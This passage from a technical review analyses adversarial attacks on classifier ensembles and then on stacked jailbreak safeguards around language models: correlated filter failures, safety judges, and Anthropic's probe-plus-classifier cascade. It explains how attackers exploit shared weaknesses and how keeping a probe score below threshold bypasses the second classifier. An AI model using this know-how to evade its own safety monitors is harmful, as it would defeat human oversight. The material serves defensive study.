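The linear members A, B and C from the earlier example have margins of $1+10\delta_1$, $1+2\delta_2$ and $1-1.6\delta_1$. If the system returns averaged logits, the attacker can raise each input value in turn by 0.01 and see the average margin rise by 0.028 and 0.007. These two slopes are enough to find the smallest perturbation that fools the ensemble, and A is the only member it fools. But the attacker cannot tell from the replies that A is responsible, because three identical members with margins of $1+2.8\delta_1+0.67\delta_2$ would give the same replies to every query.

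Other kinds of reply give more away.

| What the system returns | What the attacker can measure | Does it expose a weak member? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | Slope of the average | Not if the members are linear |
| Averaged probabilities | Slope, and any sudden partial drop | Sometimes |
| Vote count | Every switch by a member | Yes |
| Majority label only | Whether the majority has changed | Only near a tie |
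| Label from a random member | Error rate over repeated queries | Yes |

If the system reports its vote count, the attacker can see A's error at $\delta_1 = -0.1$, where the count changes from 3–0 to 2–1. If the system instead picks a member at random, a third of its answers are wrong just past that point, and ten repeated queries have a 98% chance of producing at least one error. The attacker can learn even more if the members are picked with unequal probabilities. If the attacker knows that these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an error rate near 30% suggests that the second member is wrong.

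Measuring slopes one value at a time is slow for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a single step would take more than 3,000 queries. Square Attack, a leading score-based attack, instead tries square-shaped changes at random and keeps those that help. According to Zimmer and Karame, most query attacks begin with a binary search for the decision boundary and then look for a smaller change that still crosses it.

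### Why attackers combine several surrogates

An attack on several surrogates is more likely to exploit a weakness that the target shares, because an input that fools one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that surrogate alone. Similarly, a model trained on more data usually does better on new data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches to paste into photographs and tested them on six object detectors that they had not used to make the patches. The six detectors' mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, averaged 55% with a patch made on the detector YOLOv3 and 41% with one made on YOLOv5. It was 37% with a patch made by averaging the losses of both YOLO detectors, and 12% with a patch made on the same two detectors using Chen and colleagues' own method, the Common Weakness Attack.

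### The Common Weakness Attack, step by step

The attack looks for an input that fools every surrogate and still fools them if it moves slightly. Let $\ell_i(x)$ be the log of the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the correct class, and let $\ell(x)$ be the same quantity for the surrogates' averaged logits. The attacker wants to lower both. In the version with momentum, each iteration has three steps:

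1. Move a short distance in the wrong direction, which makes the image easier to classify: $x^0 = \Pi\big(x_t + r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_t))\big)$.
2. Attack the $n$ surrogates one after another, each from the point where the previous step ended: $\hat m \leftarrow \mu \hat m + \dfrac{\nabla \ell_i(x^{i-1})}{\|\nabla \ell_i(x^{i-1})\|_2}$, then $x^i = \Pi\big(x^{i-1} - \beta \hat m\big)$.
3. Add the whole movement to the outer momentum and update the input: $m \leftarrow \mu m + (x^n - x_t)$, then $x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$.

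Here $r$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes, $\mu$ controls how much earlier movement carries over, and $\Pi$ keeps the change within the budget. The backward move favours wide regions of error over narrow ones, which are more likely to be specific to the surrogates. The separate steps favour points where the surrogates' gradients agree. Because the attack scales each gradient to unit length, a surrogate with large gradients does not dominate, although it can when the attacker averages logits.

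Chen and colleagues justify the separate steps with a bound on the average squared distance between $x$ and the surrogates' nearest optima $p_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $g_i$ is surrogate $i$'s gradient and $M$ depends on the curvature. A squared distance is never negative, so the printed bound fails wherever the gradients mostly agree. It does hold, under their quadratic approximation, where the gradients sum to zero, which is where an attack on the surrogates' average loss stops. At such a point, it says only that smaller gradients mean closer optima. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this theorem.

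In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, to attack 31 image classifiers at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. They report a success rate against strong defences 30% higher than that of a momentum attack on averaged logits. Combined with another transfer attack, SSA, the method succeeded on 97.5% of images against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them. The same combination made Google's Bard chatbot misdescribe 12 of 100 images, and 28 of 100 at twice the budget.

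The attack did especially well when any one surrogate resembled the target. Taking separate steps preserves that surrogate's gradient, which averaging tends to mask. This matters for hidden ensembles because the attacker may only need surrogates that resemble enough members to change the combined answer.

### Opposite weights can both help

In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), Tang, Wang and colleagues also attack one surrogate at a time. Their method, SMER, uses each surrogate four times per iteration, in random order. After each step, it adjusts the weights on the surrogates' logits to raise the loss of their weighted average.

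With two classes, this adjustment lowers a surrogate's weight in proportion to its margin. This shifts weight towards surrogates that already misclassify the input, the opposite of min-max weighting. But the weights have little effect on the direction of the single-surrogate steps, because SMER normalises each gradient. The weight cancels out with two classes, and with more it affects only how far the gradient concentrates on the strongest rival class. Most of the finished attack's advantage probably comes from the separate steps.

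The next table compares SMER with AdaEA, an earlier attack that adapts the weights and filters out disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. Each attack used four surrogates and a budget of 16/255. The targets were three convolutional networks and three vision transformers.

| Surrogates | AdaEA: convolutional targets | SMER: convolutional targets | AdaEA: transformer targets | SMER: transformer targets |
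|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 78.9% | 91.4% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| Four transformers | 61.9% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| Two of each | 74.2% | 85.8% | 71.6% | 83.4% |

Against transformer targets, using transformer surrogates instead of convolutional ones raised SMER's success rate by 47 points, while switching from AdaEA to SMER raised the success rate by only 9 to 12 points. An attacker who does not know the target's design can use a mixture of the two kinds of surrogate, which did reasonably well against both kinds of target. SMER also beat a plain average of the surrogates, but it computes four times as many attack gradients per iteration, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

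Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, move weight the other way. If surrogate $i$ has loss $L_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^b}{\sum_j (L_{\max}/L_j)^b}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest loss and $b$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With losses of 4, 2 and 1 and $b = 1$, the weights are 14%, 29% and 57%, so the surrogate that resists most gets the largest weight. Without this adjustment, the attack fooled one of Cao and colleagues' four transformers on nearly every image but two of the others on less than 80%.

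Cao and colleagues also alter the surrogates, making three variants of each transformer by switching off some of its attention heads at random, randomly rescaling its attention scores, or mixing its internal features. An automatic search chooses how much randomness to add by testing how well attacks on each variant transfer to the other surrogates. The full method beat the best earlier attack by an average of 15.3 percentage points on convolutional targets. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) multiplies surrogates with less computation, turning three transformers into 36 classifiers by taking a prediction from each of their 12 blocks.

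SMER gives more weight to surrogates that the attack already fools, ViT-EnsembleAttack gives more to those it does not yet fool, and the Common Weakness Attack uses no weights. All three beat earlier methods in their designers' tests, so the direction of the weighting cannot explain their success.

### Does theory favour varied surrogates?

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, published at the ICML conference in 2025, treat the target as a random draw from a population of models. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss over that population, and let $x^*$ be the allowed input with the highest average loss. The transfer error of an attacked input $x$ is $L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible one. With squared loss and a correct label $y$ of +1 or −1, this equals

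$$L_P(x^*) \;-\; \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 \;-\; \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' average output. Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity. They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and varied, but warn that he cannot maximise both terms at once.

A larger variance does not always mean the attack fools more models. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the population has two models. If both output −1, the vulnerability is 4, the variance is 0 and the attack fools both. If they output −3 and +1, the vulnerability is still 4, but the variance is also 4. The transfer error is lower in the second case, although the attack fools only one model.

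Yao and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the transfer error is at most

$$4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

for $N$ surrogates. $R_N$ measures their complexity, $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates' parameters depend on one another and equals 1 when they are independent. Diversity in this bound therefore means independent parameters, not varied predictions. The bound favours more surrogates, simpler ones and more independent ones.

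The theorem assumes that the attacker finds the input with the highest average loss on his surrogates. Its main version also assumes that surrogates and target come from the same distribution of parameters, though Yao and colleagues describe an extension that relaxes this second assumption. The transfer error cannot exceed $\beta$, and even with independent surrogates, the square root falls below $\beta$ at 95% confidence only when $N$ exceeds 90. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for an attacker with four or ten surrogates.

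To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks of six designs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and used them to attack a ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates, using up to 18 in one attack. But the variance in the surrogates' predictions was about ten times smaller than the loss during the attacks. When they varied the number of surrogates on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundred times smaller than the loss and sometimes fell while success rose. The tests support using more surrogates but give little evidence that varied predictions make an attack transfer.

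### How do diverse ensembles fare against transfer?

Diversity training aims to stop attacks from passing between members, so it should work better against transfer attacks than white-box ones. The original papers claim larger gains against transfer attacks, but retests by other groups were less favourable. In the DVERGE experiments, transferred attacks left ADP with almost no accuracy. In the LOTOS experiments, TRS helped one network design but not another.

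Even if attacks rarely transfer between an ensemble's members, attacks made on outside models may still transfer to them. DVERGE's low transfer rates were measured with attacks made on one member at a time. An attacker with several surrogate models searches for weaknesses that many models share, and the members may share them too.

Zimmer and Karame trained each member on a separate part of the data, which made the members differ without a diversity term. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training changes a network's parameters. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, averaging the members' logits in each ensemble. The transfer attack was the Common Weakness Attack with ten surrogates, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

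| Target | Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Seven members, same data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven members, same data | 0.001 | 92% | 28% | 35% |
| Three members, separate data | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Three members, separate data | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
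| Seven members, separate data | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Seven members, separate data | 0.001 | 74% | 67% | 29% |

An ensemble of seven members trained on the same data at the usual learning rate of 0.1 was no better than a single member against the transfer attack, which fooled it on essentially every image. It did better against query attacks. Training the seven members on separate data helped much more against transfer, but accuracy on unaltered images was 10 percentage points lower than when they were trained on the same data.

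A lower learning rate improved accuracy under transfer attacks and usually reduced it under query attacks. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to smoothness. A low learning rate makes the loss less smooth as the input changes, so the network's gradients align less with those of the surrogate used in a transfer attack. They measured a fall in the median cosine similarity between the two gradients from about 0.25 towards zero. But a less smooth network also tends to have adversarial examples closer to the original image, where a query attack can find them.

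The transfer results probably overstate how well these defences work, because all ten surrogates used the default training settings. An attacker could instead train surrogates at a low learning rate or on small shares of the data. In the LOTOS experiments, smoother surrogates removed the benefit of clipping. A low learning rate also helped less on ImageNet. Reducing it there from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 21%, but lowered accuracy by 13 points on unaltered images and by 11 points under query attacks.

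### Can one set of training settings resist both attacks?

Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size for settings that did well against both attacks. The last row below is calculated from the differences they report between their results and those of adversarial training.

| Target | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
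|---|---|---|---|
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven members, same data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five members, separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three members, separate data with uneven classes, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning needs much less compute than adversarial training, which can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, but it gives less protection against either attack. An attacker can also try both attacks on every image. The five-member ensemble keeps 62% accuracy against one and 44% against the other, so its accuracy against both could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

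### What changes with white-box access

An attacker who knows the members can attack them directly, so making the target unlike the attacker's surrogate models no longer helps. The gain from a low learning rate should disappear, and may reverse, since it produces less smooth networks, which tend to be fooled by smaller changes to the input. Zimmer and Karame ran no white-box tests, but results for ordinary ensembles suggest how large the drop in accuracy could be. Their ensemble of seven members trained on the same data kept 40% accuracy after 500 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.031. In the DVERGE experiments, an ordinary eight-member ensemble had 0.0% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.02.

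Training the members on separate data may still make their weaknesses conflict, but a low transfer rate is not enough to show that they do. Limiting the system's replies to a majority label also no longer helps, because the attacker can compute every member's margin himself.

The advice to collect many varied surrogates also stops applying once the attacker has access to the members, because he no longer needs an input that generalises to unknown models. He only needs to fool enough known members to change the ensemble's answer. Adversarial training, by contrast, does not depend on keeping the members secret.

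## Do these results hold for stacked filters around language models?

These results hold only partly for stacked filters. Developers often surround a language model with several safeguards, such as a filter on incoming prompts and a second model that checks the answers, to stop jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get harmful help that the model would normally refuse. If the system blocks a prompt whenever any safeguard flags it, an attacker has to get past all of them, so one weak member can't let an attack through on its own, as it can when outputs are averaged. But safeguards often fail on the same inputs, as image classifiers do, which limits how much protection each extra one adds.

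### What a weak member costs when any member can block

Adding a filter to such a stack can only reduce the set of prompts that get through, as long as the filter inspects prompts without changing them. In the earlier example with linear members A, B and C, fooling A alone is enough to make the averaged logits give the wrong answer. When the three are stacked instead, no change of any size gets past all of them, because A and C are never wrong on the same input.

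The price is false refusals, since every filter can also block harmless prompts. If filter $i$ wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of them and the filters err independently, the stack wrongly blocks

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives bounds on the combined alarm rate of detectors that raise an alarm when any one fires. The combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, however correlated the detectors are. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless prompts therefore block between 1% and 3% together, or 2.97% if they err independently. In the same paper, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 test cases and the best pair caught 48, but adding a third detector did not increase the total.

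A filter that stops no attacks therefore adds little except false refusals. It can also weaken the stack if the operator will accept only a fixed rate of false refusals, because its own false refusals count towards that limit and the operator has to make the good filters more lenient.

### How correlation reduces the benefit of a second filter

Suppose two filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same harmful prompts. The share that gets past both is

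$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of filter $i$'s failures, counting a miss as 1 and a block as 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to define when stacking pays. It follows from the definition of correlation: the probability that both filters fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, and the covariance is $\rho$ times the two standard deviations.

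If each filter fails on a tenth of the prompts, the joint failure rate is 0.01 when they fail independently and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 when the correlation between their failures is 0.5. With that correlation, the second filter stops 45% of the prompts that pass the first, instead of 90%. At a correlation of 1, it stops none of them.

Two filters may not complement each other even if the correlation between their misses is low. If one filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and the other misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

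The identity also assumes a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who can try many prompts and keep one that works does much better than the average suggests, which is also a problem for the independence argument for votes.

### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, using 100 harmful requests. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

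- whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the identity requires
- how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

For example, an attacker might have two wordings of one request, each of which gets past a different filter. Both filters are then vulnerable on that request, but neither wording gets past both.

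For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much agreement the attack itself produces by running it three times on the undefended Vicuna and recording which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620, and the three comparisons ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. No pair of safeguards exceeded the average by a measurable amount, since the highest, 0.646, fell within that range. Differences in how easily particular requests succeed against Vicuna accounted for 71% of the average correlation among pairs without the guard classifier, a separate model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers.

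This result is weak evidence about whether effective safeguards share weaknesses, because most of these safeguards hardly affected the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, two blocked none, two more blocked 7 and 30, and the guard classifier blocked 786. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with having no defence. Comparing separate attacks on two such safeguards is almost the same as comparing two attacks on the undefended model.

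### How strong was each safeguard?

The next table gives the results on Vicuna for two different kinds of automated attack. The second tried about a thirtieth as many prompts per request as the first. The last column is based on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so it overstates how often ordinary users would be refused.

| Safeguard | Main attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
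|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for unlikely text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The middle-layer probe was a weak member against the main attack. It left the attack's success rate almost unchanged but more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts.

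The guard classifier cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but lowered the second attack's only from 22%, its rate with no safeguard, to 19%. The system prompt that encouraged refusals was useless against the main attack but was the best single defence against the second. The weak member therefore depends on the attack, which is a better argument for stacking than any of the measured correlations.

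### Can separate tests predict the whole stack?

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the main attack against complete stacks on Vicuna. They compared the results with a prediction that counted a request as successful only if separate attacks on each member had all succeeded.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
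| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between members. However, the prediction would be too low even if the safeguards did nothing, because each separate attack sometimes fails by chance. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. By the identity, two runs would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67% of requests. The prediction for the two probes was also 67%, and they blocked none of the prompts from the main attack. Chance probably explains part of the gap for the six-member stack as well.

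The false refusals can't be due to randomness in the attack, because no attack was involved. Tested alone, the members refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that every member had passed. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, one by adding a system prompt and the other by altering the user's prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The formula for false refusals does not cover members that change the model's input.

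Safeguards that alter prompts may also help an attacker. On one set of 100 attack prompts, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 53% with the vote over altered copies of each prompt and 42% without it. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

The other Llama-2 results are harder to use. The undefended model resisted about 85% of attacks, which left too few successes to compare pairs reliably. The seven-member stack stopped all 300 attacks on it, but also refused all 100 harmless prompts, half of which Llama-2 refused by itself. Both targets are small and old, so the correlations and success rates may not hold for current systems.

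### Evidence from newer systems

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured correlation among newer models used as safety judges. The judges checked actions proposed by AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other tools. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. The four judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, though the older Opus 4.8 handled nearly half of the batches meant for Opus 5. A fifth safeguard used 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

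Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. By the identity, the correlation between their failures is about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

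$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

where $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the members' own miss rates. For the two judges, $n$ is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four judges were worth 1.65, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company did not clearly help.

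A member's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to the ensemble. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

These results do not show that rules and judges fail independently. Yang's formal tests of independence were inconclusive, and on a separate collection of risky code, the rule–judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area they were not written for. Most importantly, nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid their patterns and focus on fooling the judge.

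Work on general-purpose judges also finds shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges for estimating a consensus. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items in a labelling task, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Neither paper tested safety filters, but when every judge errs on the same item, even a rule that lets any one judge flag it does not help.

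Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including sets of filters in which any one could reject a prompt. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations still gave substantial protection with little loss of answer quality. They mainly compared the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which they chose partly because both are easy to attack. They report that the defences also work on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

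*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test against people trying to break a current system. It describes the safeguards Anthropic uses for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

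The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But a weak member matters more here than in a system that blocks any exchange either member flags, because the classifier checks only exchanges whose probe score reaches a threshold. An attacker can therefore bypass the classifier by keeping the probe's score below that threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, a weakness that could let an attack through at this first stage.
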